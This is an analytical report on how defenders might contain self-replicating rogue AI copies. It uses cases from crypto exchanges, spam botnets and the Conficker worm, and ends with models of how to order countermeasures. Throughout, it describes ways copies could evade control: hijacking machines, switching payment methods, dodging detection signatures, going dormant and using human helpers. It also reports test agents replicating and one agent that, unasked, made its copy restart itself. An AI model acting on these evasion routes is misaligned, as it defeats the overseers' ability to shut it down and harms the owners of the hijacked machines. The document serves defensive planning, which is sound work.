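Cryptocurrency appeals to anyone who can't pass a bank's identity checks. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that people can create accounts and transfer funds without registering or identifying themselves, and that transfers are irreversible. They list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining cryptocurrency with AI, but say researchers still need to work out which of these dangers are realistic.

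Some cryptocurrencies are much easier to freeze than others. Bitcoin is hard to freeze because it has no issuer and many independent computers maintain its ledger, called a blockchain. No company can block a balance whose owner holds the secret key. The operators of these computers could in principle refuse to process someone's transactions, but blockchains are designed to keep working even when some operators are hostile.

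A stablecoin is a token, usually issued by a company, whose price follows an ordinary currency. Tether, which issues the dollar-linked stablecoin USDT, can block an address so that the USDT there can no longer move. An exchange can freeze any coins it holds for a customer, including bitcoin, because it has the keys.

A freeze works against copies that keep their money on a cooperative exchange or in a token with a cooperative issuer. It favours copies that hold their own keys to coins that have no issuer. Swapping one token for another can take minutes, so warning the owner in advance could make the freeze useless.

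### Garantex and Grinex

Garantex was a Russian cryptocurrency exchange that had processed at least $96 billion in transactions since April 2019, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2025). The United States sanctioned it in 2022, but it kept trading. On 6 March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web domain and froze more than $26 million of its cryptocurrency, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The next day, American prosecutors unsealed charges against two of its executives. Tether also blocked its wallets.

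This financial strike was unusually forceful, yet a successor called Grinex opened within days. Crystal Intelligence, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that someone had registered Grinex's domain in 2024 and set up its email that December. The site lay dormant until 10 March, four days after the seizure. In *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token*, TRM Labs reports that Kyrgyz government records show Grinex was also incorporated in December 2024, so the plan had apparently been in place for about three months.

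The owners had also prepared a different token, A7A5, a rouble-linked stablecoin whose issuer would not freeze it at Washington's request. CryptoPotato's *Garantex Successor Grinex Collapses Days After Coordinated Wallet Exploit* reports that Garantex began moving funds into A7A5 in early 2025, before the seizure. Customers with frozen balances later received the same value in A7A5 at Grinex, so they could trade again even though the authorities still held the frozen assets.

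The freeze was small compared with Garantex's turnover, which helps to explain the quick recovery. Syrotin (2025), in *Same Garantex, Different Sauce. “New” Russian Exchange Grinex Launched*, estimates that Garantex processed over 14.5 billion dollars in 2024, or about 40 million a day. The 26 million dollars frozen in March was less than one day's turnover. Turnover isn't the money an exchange owns, so the loss may still have hurt, but it did not remove the customers or the staff.

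It is less clear how completely Grinex replaced Garantex. By early June 2025 Grinex had received about 41.7 million USDT, little more than one day of Garantex's business. But a Financial Times investigation that month, cited in ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025), found that Grinex had moved billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency. The two figures could both be right if most of the trade had shifted to A7A5. In that case the strike cut Garantex's successor off from much of the dollar-linked system but did not end the business.

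The United States sanctioned Grinex in August 2025. In April 2026 the exchange suspended operations after losing more than a billion roubles (over 10 million dollars) in a theft that it blamed on Western intelligence services, according to The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack*. The thieves swapped all the stolen funds into TRX, a coin that Tether cannot freeze. In July the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported that trading in A7A5 had fallen by 96% under sanctions (*Санкційна петля затягнулася*, 2026).

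Grinex lasted about 13 months. Its collapse suggests that a replacement can be weaker than the original. Grinex had complained of constant pressure from sanctions and blocked wallets. The collapse doesn't show that the freeze of March 2025 eventually worked, because the theft and the later sanctions were separate from the freeze.

### How long a replacement takes

The cases differ greatly in how much time they gave defenders:

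| What was lost | Time to replace it | What determined the time |
|---|---|---|
| A spammer's web domain | Minutes | Another cost only a few dollars |
| Fake Twitter accounts | Partial recovery within two weeks | Sellers found or already had accounts that the classifier missed |
| A merchant account, with no spare | Days to weeks | A bank or middleman had to accept a new merchant |
| A merchant account, with a spare at another bank | Almost none | The program already had the second account |
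| The Garantex exchange | Four days | The owners had spent months preparing Grinex |

To see how these differences affect a second strike, suppose copies replace lost accounts at a steady average rate. If the average wait is *T* days, the share that have found a replacement after *d* days is 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*). After a week, over 99% have done so if the average wait is one day, but only about 28% if it is three weeks. If a quarter of the copies had a spare account from the start, that 28% rises to 46%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much spare accounts reduce the time that a slow bank would otherwise leave for a second strike.

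Savings have the same effect. A copy that rents a GPU at one to two dollars an hour and has 1,000 dollars in bitcoin can keep running for three to six weeks after losing its income, and it might find a new way to earn money in that time. A freeze is more dangerous to a copy that has little in reserve or is about to need a large sum.

Terminating an account stops the copy's machine immediately, so that copy can't look for another account. Other copies have to replace it, and they need money to rent machines. Freezing the copies' funds at the same time as terminating the accounts could prevent them from paying. If the freeze came a month earlier, the copies would have that month to find other money while their machines were still running.

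Customer checks work best if they are already in place when the closures begin. They don't remove any copies, but they could lengthen the search for a new cloud account from minutes to days. Nobody has measured that delay for AI agents. A test could give agents a budget, close their accounts without warning and record how long they took to rent another machine, with and without identity checks. Some agents should have spare accounts, because testing only unprepared agents would overstate the delay.

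## Blocking networks and matching signatures

Neither network blocks nor detection signatures remove a copy of the AI by themselves. They are also often easier to evade than a frozen bank account, because a copy may need only minutes to move to a new network address or change a file.

### Addresses, names and routes

Machines on the internet have numerical addresses, and an internet provider can drop all traffic to or from the addresses on a list. Blocking an address cuts off a copy of the AI until it moves to another address. It also cuts off everything else at the blocked address, which can include thousands of websites.

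Blocking an address can cut off unrelated websites that share it. Under Italy's Piracy Shield, a system for blocking illegal football streams, Italian internet providers must block an address or domain name within 30 minutes of a copyright owner reporting it. The regulator does not publish the list, but Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, reconstructed it from a leaked copy. In February 2024, less than a month after the system started, a block on one address belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy.

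A domain name is a readable label such as example.com, and the domain name system looks up the address behind it. A provider can block a name by not answering the lookup or by giving a false answer. This leaves other websites at the same address reachable, and it still works if the target moves to a new address under the same name. It does not stop a copy that registers a new name or connects by address alone.

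In June 2025, Piracy Shield was blocking about 18,800 names and 10,800 addresses. Researchers found that it had mistakenly cut off, wholly or partly, 510 sites unrelated to streaming. Blocked names accounted for only two of them, according to APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025). The other 508 came from 131 blocked addresses, according to slides from a talk at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. Blocking the wrong name can still do a lot of damage. In October 2024, a copyright owner reported a name that Google uses to deliver files, and Italians lost access to Google Drive and YouTube for several hours.

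Address blocks also tend to stay in place after their targets have moved. Of the 10,918 blocked addresses that Sommese and colleagues confirmed, 98.6% were still blocked in June 2025, although many appeared to be leased and streamers may already have moved elsewhere. One hosting company had more than 1,000 of the blocked addresses in 15 small ranges, which suggests that streamers were rotating through them. If a copy of an AI moved in the same way, the block would affect whoever rented the address next.

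Defenders can also use routing to take an entire hosting company offline. The internet consists of separate networks that carry one another's traffic. If the networks that connect the company to the rest of the internet stop carrying its traffic, a copy on its machines can't get back online by changing its name or moving to another of the company's addresses. The company's honest customers are disconnected too, which may be acceptable when most of its customers are criminals, but cutting off a major cloud company would disconnect a huge number of legitimate businesses.

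### The McColo disconnection

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose machines controlled botnets that sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). After a Washington Post investigation, the two networks that connected McColo to the internet cut it off on 11 November 2008. The hijacked computers around the world stayed infected but stopped sending spam because they no longer received instructions.

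Google's *2008* (2009), a review of that year's spam, put the fall at 70%. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* put it at about 60%, and noted that other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam, thought the lowest estimates came from firms that counted messages only after filtering with such lists had removed most of the botnets' output. Four days after the disconnection, McColo found a reseller that connected it to another network. The new connection lasted only a few hours, but the botnets started sending spam again in that time.

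Spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to recover fully. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports average growth of 1.2% a day in the first quarter of 2009. Compounded, that rate makes up a 70% fall in about 100 days. In a press release carried in Dark Reading's *Eleven* (2009), a German email company dated the recovery to early February, several weeks earlier than Google's date. The two companies measured different customers' mail, so both dates may be right.

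Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets, or running them below full capacity to avoid drawing attention to their new hosts. Later disconnections had less effect. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), spam recovered within a month of the host 3FN going down and within two days of Real Host going down. Adaptation may explain part of this, but those hosts may also have carried a smaller share of the world's spam. Defenders then began taking down whole botnets, but spam held fairly steady in early 2010 because spammers could rent or build others.

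The disconnection also made some spam filters less useful. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied the mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Messages rejected because the sender's address was on a blocklist fell by a larger proportion than spam overall. Another filter, which rejected mail to nonexistent recipients, had caught as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the disconnection and caught about 50,000 afterwards.

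McColo's botnets had apparently sent much of the spam that was easiest to recognise. Spam that survived the disconnection was therefore more likely to survive the blocklist too, which put the overlap ratio above one. The two measures had looked quite different, since one cut off the botnets' controllers and the other rejected mail by the sender's address. Clayton's figures don't show how far above one the ratio was, because the provider used the blocklist for only a few customers and was adjusting it at the time.

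### Taking over a control channel

Defenders can take over a connection instead of cutting it. They register or seize the domain names that hijacked machines contact for orders, then point those names at their own server, called a sinkhole. Zeigast, in *Conficker Sinkhole*, describes one that sent the machines nothing but recorded their visits. The machines could not get new orders through those names, and defenders could tell internet providers which customers had infected machines.

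Srizbi, one of the botnets that depended on McColo, faced both kinds of countermeasure. After the disconnection, the security firm FireEye registered the domain names that Srizbi's machines would try next. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) reports that this worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford it and the botnet's owners regained control. Registering the names suited the disconnection, because machines that had lost their controllers had to look for new ones. It failed because the infected machines could keep trying new names and FireEye had to keep paying to register them.

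A sinkhole would probably do less harm to AI agents than to spam-sending computers, which are idle without orders, because each copy of an AI carries its own instructions and can decide what to do next. Losing contact would matter most to copies that divide work among themselves, sell a service at a fixed address, or use a commercial model over the internet with a stolen key. Copies that rely on a commercial model would stop working altogether if defenders blocked their route to it.

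Blocking a source of model weights would have a similarly uneven effect. In the Palisade tests, it would have stopped the few replications in which the agent downloaded weights from Hugging Face, but not the majority, in which it copied them from the previous machine. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, switched from downloading to carrying a file that it used to work out where machines were located. Its first version fetched the file from an outside website, but after the website's owners moved it, the next version included a copy.

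### Conficker's response to domain blocking

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and it infected millions of Windows computers. Every day each infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for new code. Conficker's creators could generate the same list, so they needed to register only one name to reach every machine that tried it.

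Researchers worked out how the list was made, and in early 2009 a coalition of companies and domain registries began registering or blocking each day's names in advance. Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) reports that a heavily rewritten version of Conficker began to spread less than three weeks later, on 4 March, and Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) gives the same date for its discovery. Some accounts put it in February, probably because researchers labelled the versions differently. Porras and colleagues' C was Microsoft's D, and Microsoft's C was a smaller revision found in February.

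From 1 April the new version generated 50,000 names a day. It spread them over 110 top-level domains, such as .ca and .ie, compared with five in the first version and eight in the second. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000, once a day.

This made complete blocking much harder, but it also meant that each open name reached fewer machines. If defenders missed 1% of the names, the old method would leave two or three open each day and the new one would leave 500. Each machine now tried only one name in a hundred, so a single open name would reach only about 1% of the machines in a day. The attackers would have needed about 100 open names to reach 63%.

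The other main change, peer-to-peer contact, could make up for that loss of reach, because infected machines could now find one another and pass on new code directly. If one open name reached 1% of a million machines, 10,000 of them would have an update to share with the rest. Some members of the coalition came to think that the 50,000 names were a decoy, meant to use up defenders' time while the peer-to-peer network delivered the updates.

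The new version also limited the data a sinkhole could collect. It skipped addresses on a built-in list and contacted any other address only once, no matter how many domain names pointed to it.

Defenders did better against the longer list than they had expected. In under three weeks they brought in registries from more than 100 countries, although *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) notes that some would not block names without a court order. With a new list every day, even a one-day delay could leave names unblocked. The longer list also included more names that were already registered, so registries had to check for legitimate websites before blocking. InternetNews' *Conficker* reported 300,000 blocked domains just before 1 April, which is only six days' worth at the new rate.

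Members of the coalition told the Rendon Group that their greatest success was keeping the botnet's authors from gaining control of it. But nearly a million machines had moved to the new version despite the blocking. On 7 April another update, which could travel over the peer-to-peer network, began installing spam software and fake antivirus programs on them.

Domain blocking also left the infections in place. A year after Conficker appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still had one of its two earliest versions, and the number was no longer falling noticeably. The peer-to-peer version fell from more than a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December.

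This may be because the adaptation made infected machines easier to find. They had to search the internet for one another, and Porras and colleagues released a tool that recognised the resulting traffic. If many owners found the worm with that tool, adapting to the domain block made it more vulnerable to a signature, which would be collateral sensitivity. Nobody seems to have measured how many did, and the two groups of machines may have differed in other ways. Conficker's developers also had to write and distribute each new version themselves, whereas an AI copy might look for another route as soon as it noticed a block.

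### What a signature can match

The simplest signature is a fingerprint, a short value calculated from the exact contents of a file. It rarely produces a false match, but almost any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. A code signature matches a distinctive part of a program's code, so it can still match when other parts change. A behavioural signature matches what a program does, such as the files it opens or the machines it contacts.

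Conficker's developers kept releasing slightly different files, so exact fingerprints were useful only briefly. Code signatures could last longer. The February revision was 86% similar to the version before it, so many signatures for the old code would probably still have matched. The March rewrite left as little as 15% of the earlier code untouched, but researchers had reliable signatures for it by 30 March, less than four weeks after it started spreading. Makers of network scanners quickly added them.

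Conficker also attacked the software that used signatures, blocking access to antivirus companies' websites and shutting down programs whose names matched a list of 23 security tools. Network scanners still worked because they examined the machine from outside. An AI agent with full control of a hijacked machine could likewise interfere with security software there, but signature checks run from another machine, or on a cloud company's own records, would be harder for it to disable.

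Air and colleagues list four signals that defenders might use to detect AI copies: large file transfers, unusual use of GPUs, new programs for running a model, and network scanning. They did not test how often a defender would notice these signals. Their agents used four different methods to transfer weights, so a signature based on one method would have missed many replicas, as would one based on a single replica's file layout.

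Other features are more costly to change:

| Feature | What changing it would cost a copy | Who else has it |
|---|---|---|
| File names, folders and startup scripts | Almost nothing | Depends on the name or script |
| Exact fingerprint of the weights | Little | Everyone who downloaded the same file |
| Method of transferring files | Little, if another method is available | Most server operators |
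| Size of the weights | Some ability, or the effort of finding a smaller model that is as good | Anyone running a model of similar size |
| Need for GPUs or similar chips | Much slower operation, or a move to a smaller model | AI developers, researchers and many other businesses |

The larger Qwen model's weights are about 119 gigabytes, so moving them within an hour requires an average of at least 264 megabits per second. A copy could make the transfer less conspicuous by slowing it down, but at 10 megabits per second the transfer would take about 26 hours, which would slow the population's growth.

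Even the size of the weights can change. Air and colleagues point out that a rogue agent might train a smaller model to imitate its own, or switch to a different one. A smaller model isn't necessarily worse at replicating. In their tests, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than the larger model with 119 gigabytes of weights. Any copy that runs its own model still has to store the weights and do a lot of arithmetic, but so does every legitimate copy of the same model.

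Replication is also hard to stop because it is fast. Each replication in the tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. That is enough time for 240 to 480 replications in a row. A real copy would manage far fewer, because most attempts would fail and suitable machines would be hard to find. But if a signature match alerts somebody only after ten days, the alert could still come too late to stop the first copies from spreading.

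### Telling rogue copies from ordinary users

Suppose 100 of a million GPU servers host rogue copies, and a behavioural signature flags 95% of those servers and 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 servers with rogue copies and about 10,000 without them, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct. Closing every flagged account would seriously harm legitimate users.

A second signature with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Applied to the flagged servers, it would leave about 90 rogue copies and 100 innocent servers, few enough for people to check by hand. But legitimate companies that often move large models between machines might trigger both signatures, in which case the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

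Defenders might also try to recognise the model itself. If a suspected copy answers questions from strangers, they can compare its answers with those of known models. When a model sends its answer over the network a piece at a time, the size and timing of the pieces may identify the model even if the traffic is encrypted. Traffic analysis would not work on an agent that runs its model on the same machine, as the Palisade replicas did, because its exchanges with the model never cross the network. If an agent uses a company's commercial model, the company can see much more than outside defenders can, because it can read the agent's requests and the model's answers.

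Knowing which model is running would still not show that the copy is rogue. Anyone can download Qwen, and a stolen key gives access to the same commercial model that paying customers use. Identifying the model would be more informative if its weights had been leaked rather than released, because hardly anyone outside the company that made it would have a legitimate reason to run it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how accurately defenders could tell rogue copies from ordinary users of the same model. Anthropic's monitoring never caught half of the simulated attacks in the company's own test, which is some reason for caution. Defenders outside the company running an agent would usually know less than the company about what the agent was doing.

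### What using a signature gives away

When defenders delete files or close an account after a match, they can reveal what the signature matches. Losing one copy reveals little, because the machine may have crashed or its owner may have noticed a high electricity bill. But if every copy with a certain startup script disappears on the same afternoon while the others keep running, copies that are still in contact could infer that the signature matches the script.

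Porras and colleagues concluded that Conficker's developers were tracking efforts to stop them. The worm's second version already avoided domains connected with security researchers. In February 2009 researchers publicised a flaw in an encryption method that the worm used, and the March version contained the inventors' fix. Porras and colleagues also thought the longer list of domain names was probably a response to the coalition.

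Defenders can avoid giving this away by recording matches without acting on them. They could then remove all the recorded copies together, so that fewer were left to learn from the losses. But the copies would keep spreading while defenders waited. If the population doubled every week, for example, a two-week wait would leave four times as many copies to remove, and the delay would also harm the owners of hijacked machines.

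Defenders with two good signatures could use one for removals and keep the other secret. After the removals, the secret signature would help them estimate how many copies had survived and where. That estimate would be too low if copies that escaped the first signature also tended to escape the second, so defenders would want the two to match unrelated features, such as a file on the machine and a pattern in its network traffic.

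## Which adaptations defeat several countermeasures, and why order matters

Most of the adaptations described so far protected against a single countermeasure. A spammer who switched banks was no harder for an email filter to recognise, and a seller of fake accounts who changed registration templates still needed a way to take payments. Some adaptations protect against several countermeasures, and a planner needs to identify these adaptations before choosing the order of countermeasures.

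### Eight adaptations against five countermeasures

The table below pairs each of the five countermeasures with eight broad classes of adaptation. A compromised machine is one that a copy has hijacked. Owned hardware means processors that a copy, or someone acting for it, has bought. A dormant copy is stored but not running. Human helpers are people who sign contracts, open bank accounts or house machines for a copy, whether or not they know what they are helping.

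"Yes" means the adaptation strongly protects a copy that manages it, and "no" means it gives little or no protection. An (E) marks entries based on evidence from a test or a real case, including cases involving human criminals or ordinary malware. All other entries are inferences. Compute denial here covers only cloud providers' checks and refusals, not chip licensing or power cuts.

| Adaptation | Compute denial by providers | Account termination | Financial freeze | Network blocking | Detection signatures |
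|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New identities | Yes | Yes (E) | Partly | No | No |
| Other payment methods | Partly | No | Yes (E) | No | No |
| Compromised machines | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Partly | No |
| Owned hardware | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Decentralised communication | No | No | No | Yes (E) | Can backfire (E) |
| Altered code | No | No | No | No | Yes (E) |
| Dormancy | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
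| Human helpers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

Only eight of the 40 entries have any evidence, and most of it is about people. The evidence on new identities comes from sellers of fake Twitter accounts, and the evidence on payment methods comes from the merchants who switched banks. The entries for communication and code rely mainly on the Conficker worm, whose peer-to-peer traffic also gave researchers something new to recognise. Full escape by an AI is still hypothetical (Sourbut, 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*), so nobody has yet seen a rogue population face any of these countermeasures.

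The row for compromised machines is the strongest. In the Palisade tests, the new copies ran on hacked servers without renting any computing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes a related method in criminal use. In the summer of 2026, the security firm Symantec set up a decoy AI service and captured the instructions of an attack agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent looks for AI models that others have left exposed on the internet and uses them for its reasoning. The victims pay for the computing, and the attackers have no account for the AI provider to ban, so one adaptation avoids both account termination and financial freezes. However, people built and ran this agent, and the decoy did not execute its tools, so the case is better evidence of the method than of its effectiveness.

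Some of the other adaptations may be hard for an AI to manage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Models have improved since then, and a human helper would remove the problem. Paying in cryptocurrency avoids the banks, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists AI services that already accept it. The copy still has to earn the money. The paper cites one agent that made about 200 dollars in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, which would barely cover a week's rent on the cheapest suitable GPU.

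Dormancy is the least tested of these adaptations. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines an AI that hides its weights across many consumer devices and restarts when the news shows that defenders are relaxing. The closest laboratory result, from two runs reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), is much more modest. In those runs an agent, without being asked, set its new copy to restart if anything stopped it. That would defeat a defender who only killed the program, but not one who wiped the machine.

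### Three measures with one weakness

Account termination, financial freezes and provider-level compute denial all act on customers. They also draw on some of the same records, since *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that cloud providers could verify identities with information they already collect for billing. Copies on compromised machines are not customers, so they do not appear in those records.

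The number of machines worth hijacking is also likely to grow, because the two smaller models that replicated in the tests by Air and colleagues fit on a high-end consumer graphics card.

Signatures can find the copies that the three customer measures miss, so they count as a second independent measure. Network blocking might be a third, although a copy that runs its own model can survive it. The five measures may therefore amount to only two or three independent ones.

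Suppose a population has 10,000 copies, of which 8,000 use rented accounts, 1,900 run on compromised machines and 100 run on owned hardware. Each countermeasure removes 90% of the copies it targets. Defenders start by terminating accounts. They can then either freeze payments to hosting companies or use signatures to find and remove copies on compromised machines.

| | Rented accounts | Compromised machines | Owned hardware | Total |
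|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| After termination | 800 | 1,900 | 100 | 2,800 |
| After termination and a freeze | 80 | 1,900 | 100 | 2,080 |
| After termination and a clean-up | 800 | 190 | 100 | 1,090 |

On the original population, the freeze would have removed 7,200 copies and the clean-up 1,710. After termination, the freeze removes 720 and the clean-up still removes 1,710. The overlap ratio with termination is about 2.7 for the freeze and 0.5 for the clean-up. The clean-up's ratio is 0.5 because termination left a population in which compromised machines make up a much larger share, not because any copy changed.

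The better second strike depends on how many copies run on rented accounts and how many on compromised machines. With 8,000 copies on rented accounts, the clean-up removes more than the freeze if at least 801 copies are on compromised machines. With fewer than that, the freeze would be more useful, even though it targets paying customers again and so overlaps with the first strike.

### When order makes no difference

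If the clean-up came first, it would leave 8,290 copies, and termination would then reduce them to 1,090, as before. If the strikes that each copy can survive are fixed, the copies left at the end are those that can survive both, regardless of order.

Cancer researchers have sorted cells this way since the work of Coldman and Goldie. *Optimal treatment and stochastic modeling of heterogeneous tumors* describes their model, which assigns each cell a type according to which treatments it resists. With *n* treatments there are 2^*n* types, so five countermeasures would give 32. Cells in the model can also acquire new resistance when they divide, so the original sorting may not stay accurate.

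Growth does not necessarily make order matter. Suppose copies on compromised machines double between the strikes, and all the new copies are on compromised machines too. Doubling 1,900 copies and then removing 90% leaves 380, and so does removing 90% first and then doubling the rest. The final total is the same in either order as long as each type grows at a steady rate and produces only its own type. But termination first leaves 2,800 copies at large between the strikes and clean-up first leaves 8,290, so termination first would still be better if each copy does harm every day it runs.

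Bacteria rarely stay in fixed types. *Steering Evolution with Sequential Therapy* (Nichol, Jeavons and colleagues, 2015) derives the exact condition under which the order of two drugs doesn't affect how bacteria evolve. Its model follows *E. coli* with four possible mutations, and so 16 possible genotypes. For each drug, a table gives the probability that a population with one genotype will end up with another if treatment lasts long enough. Order is irrelevant for every starting genotype only if multiplying the two drugs' tables gives the same result in either order. None of the pairs among 15 antibiotics met this condition, and only 0.132% of a million randomly generated pairs did.

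### What makes order matter

For a rogue population, order could matter in four ways.

Regrowth matters when copies of one type set up copies of another. Suppose that between the two countermeasures every remaining copy hijacks one machine and installs a new copy on it. If termination comes first, the 2,800 remaining copies become 5,600, and the clean-up reduces them to 1,370. If the clean-up comes first, the 8,290 remaining copies become 16,580. Termination then removes only 7,200, leaving 9,380, nearly as many as at the start.

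Regrowth also matters when a larger population grows faster. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that cooperate to break into new machines, and that succeed more often when there are more of them. The population grows only above a critical size, because below it losses outnumber additions. In one of their illustrative cases, the critical size is about 463. If it were 3,000 in the example here, terminating first would leave 2,800 copies, and their number would already be shrinking when the clean-up began. Cleaning up first would leave 8,290, enough for the population to grow. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the mix of agents stays the same as the population changes size, so their model does not cover a strike that removes mostly one type.

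Copies can also adapt during the first strike. The agents that arranged to restart their copies did so before anyone attacked them, and a real strike would give agents more reason to prepare. A copy that loses its machine immediately has no time to move, but it may have had a warning, or another copy may replace it elsewhere.

Some effects of the first countermeasure fade. In bacteria, a first antibiotic can make cells temporarily hypersensitive to a second, even if they have not evolved any resistance. Roemhild and Schulenburg (2019) call this negative hysteresis in *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. AI copies might have a comparable weak period after losing their accounts, because replacing the lost copies on new machines requires sending very large files across the network. Terminating accounts first would cause a burst of these transfers for a clean-up to detect. If the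 clean-up came first, its search would end before the burst began.

The last difference is what each side learns. When a cloud company closes an account, it can keep the contents of the rented machine and a record of the addresses the machine contacted, which might lead investigators to copies on compromised machines. The surviving copies can also learn from the closures, and might change their code before the clean-up begins.

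### Where the survivors go

Now suppose 10% of terminated copies reappear on compromised machines. Termination removes 7,200 copies from rented accounts in either order, so 720 reappear. A clean-up after termination removes 90% of those 720, leaving 72, while a clean-up before termination leaves all 720 in place.

| | Rented accounts | Compromised machines | Owned hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
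| Termination, then clean-up | 800 | 262 | 100 | 1,162 |
| Clean-up, then termination | 800 | 910 | 100 | 1,810 |

This suggests ordering countermeasures so that each one pushes the surviving copies towards what the next can reach. The last countermeasure should drive few copies to safety elsewhere, because nothing follows it to reach them.

The search for collateral sensitivity in medicine follows a similar rule, and the 2015 model shows how much the preceding drugs can matter. If every genotype is equally likely at the start, a population treated with ampicillin has a 62% probability of reaching the most resistant genotype. Giving ampicillin plus sulbactam first raises the probability to 100%. Adding cefprozil between the two lowers it to zero, because cefprozil takes the bacteria to a genotype from which ampicillin cannot select the most resistant one. In the model, about 70% of sequences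 of two to four drugs chosen without this knowledge promoted resistance to the last drug.

Experiments with live bacteria give the rule some support. *Evolutionary stability of collateral sensitivity to antibiotics* reports that the success of sequential treatment in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* depended partly on the order of the drugs. More populations died out when treatment switched to a beta-lactam, and the effect was strongest when the researchers kept giving the first drug and added the second. Defenders would do the equivalent by continuing to close accounts during the clean-up, so that copies driven off compromised machines could not easily go back to renting.

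Other rules in medicine rank treatments by strength. *Cisplatin and vinorelbine followed by ifosfamide plus epirubicin vs the opposite sequence* describes the "worst drug rule", which is to give the less active treatment first, or give more of it, to kill the cells that the stronger one would miss. *Combination Chemotherapy of Multidrug-resistant Early-stage Colon Cancer* cites a different result from a model, "best-drug-first, worst-drug-longer", which held even when resistance to the drugs overlapped. In the example, termination is the stronger strike because it removes more copies, so the worst drug rule would put the clean-up first and leave 1,810 copies instead of 1,162. Putting the stronger strike first works better here, but only because most of the copies that move are moving away from rented accounts.

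Gruetzemacher describes a proposal by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND for security that would force a very capable AI to rely on methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. The proposal is meant to prevent an attack, but the ordering rule has a similar logic, because a strike could also leave copies with only their most conspicuous options.

The rule is open to an ethical objection here. Starting with termination drives 720 more copies onto other people's machines, so the number of compromised machines rises from 1,900 to 2,620 before the clean-up begins. Some of these machines might belong to hospitals. Starting with the clean-up also puts 720 copies on other people's machines, and then leaves them there. Even so, a planner who is unsure whether they could carry out the clean-up should hesitate to start with termination.

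### Testing the rule

The benefit of the better order depends heavily on how many copies move and where they go. The table below varies those assumptions and keeps the rest of the example the same. The hidden reserve consists of copies, dormant or running, that neither strike can reach.

| Assumption | Termination first | Clean-up first |
|---|---|---|
| No copies move | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 1% of terminated copies move to compromised machines | 1,097 | 1,162 |
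| 10% do | 1,162 | 1,810 |
| 10% do, and 10% of copies removed by the clean-up move to rented accounts | 1,398 | 1,842 |
| 10% do, and 50% of copies removed by the clean-up move to rented accounts | 2,341 | 1,972 |
| 10% do, and termination gives a warning that cuts the clean-up's success from 90% to 50% | 2,210 | 1,810 |
| 10% of terminated copies move to a hidden reserve instead | 1,810 | 1,810 |
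| 10% move to compromised machines, and a hidden reserve holds another 1,000 copies | 2,162 | 2,810 |

If only 1% of terminated copies move, the better order makes a difference of only 65 copies, and defenders might reasonably choose the order that is easier to arrange. Nobody has measured the real share. Researchers might be able to measure it by adapting the termination scenario that Liu and colleagues added to their risk assessment, in which an automated process keeps scaling down the agent's services. They would have to give the agents several places to go and count how many went to each.

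The better order can also reverse. If 10% of terminated copies move to compromised machines, clean-up first works better when more than about 32% of the copies it removes would move to rented accounts. This agrees with the rule, since clean-up would then push many copies towards termination. Such a high rate seems unlikely in practice, because a copy on a compromised machine may have no money or identity with which to rent an account. But a population with savings and human helpers could reach it.

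The rule has a more serious problem if the closures warn copies on compromised machines. Termination first then remains better only if the clean-up still removes at least about 65% of those copies. A planner who considered only where the survivors would go would miss this. The clean-up could follow the closures soon enough that copies had little time to react, or it could rely on features that are hard to change, such as the need for GPUs.

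If terminated copies go straight into the hidden reserve, order makes no difference, because no later strike reaches them. Defenders would do better to find the reserve first, or to open with a strike that doesn't drive copies into it. The rule also assumes that survivors respond the same way each time. Nichol and colleagues found in 2019 experiments that bacteria often don't, and AI copies that can choose between several refuges may be no more consistent.

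If the reserve already exists, putting termination first still leaves 648 fewer copies, but this affects the outcome less. Suppose that every part of the population doubles weekly after the second strike. The better order then delays the return to 10,000 copies by about four and a half days without a reserve, but by less than three days with 1,000 copies in reserve. A third strike that could find and remove 90% of the reserve would eliminate 900 copies, a larger reduction than the better order of the first two strikes provides.

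## When to deliver the second strike

In the examples so far, the second strike came straight after the first or after one round of regrowth. Waiting longer gives survivors time to multiply, but striking too soon may mostly hit copies that the first strike would have removed anyway. Cancer doctors face a similar choice when they switch drugs, and researchers have modelled it in some detail.

### Striking while the population is small

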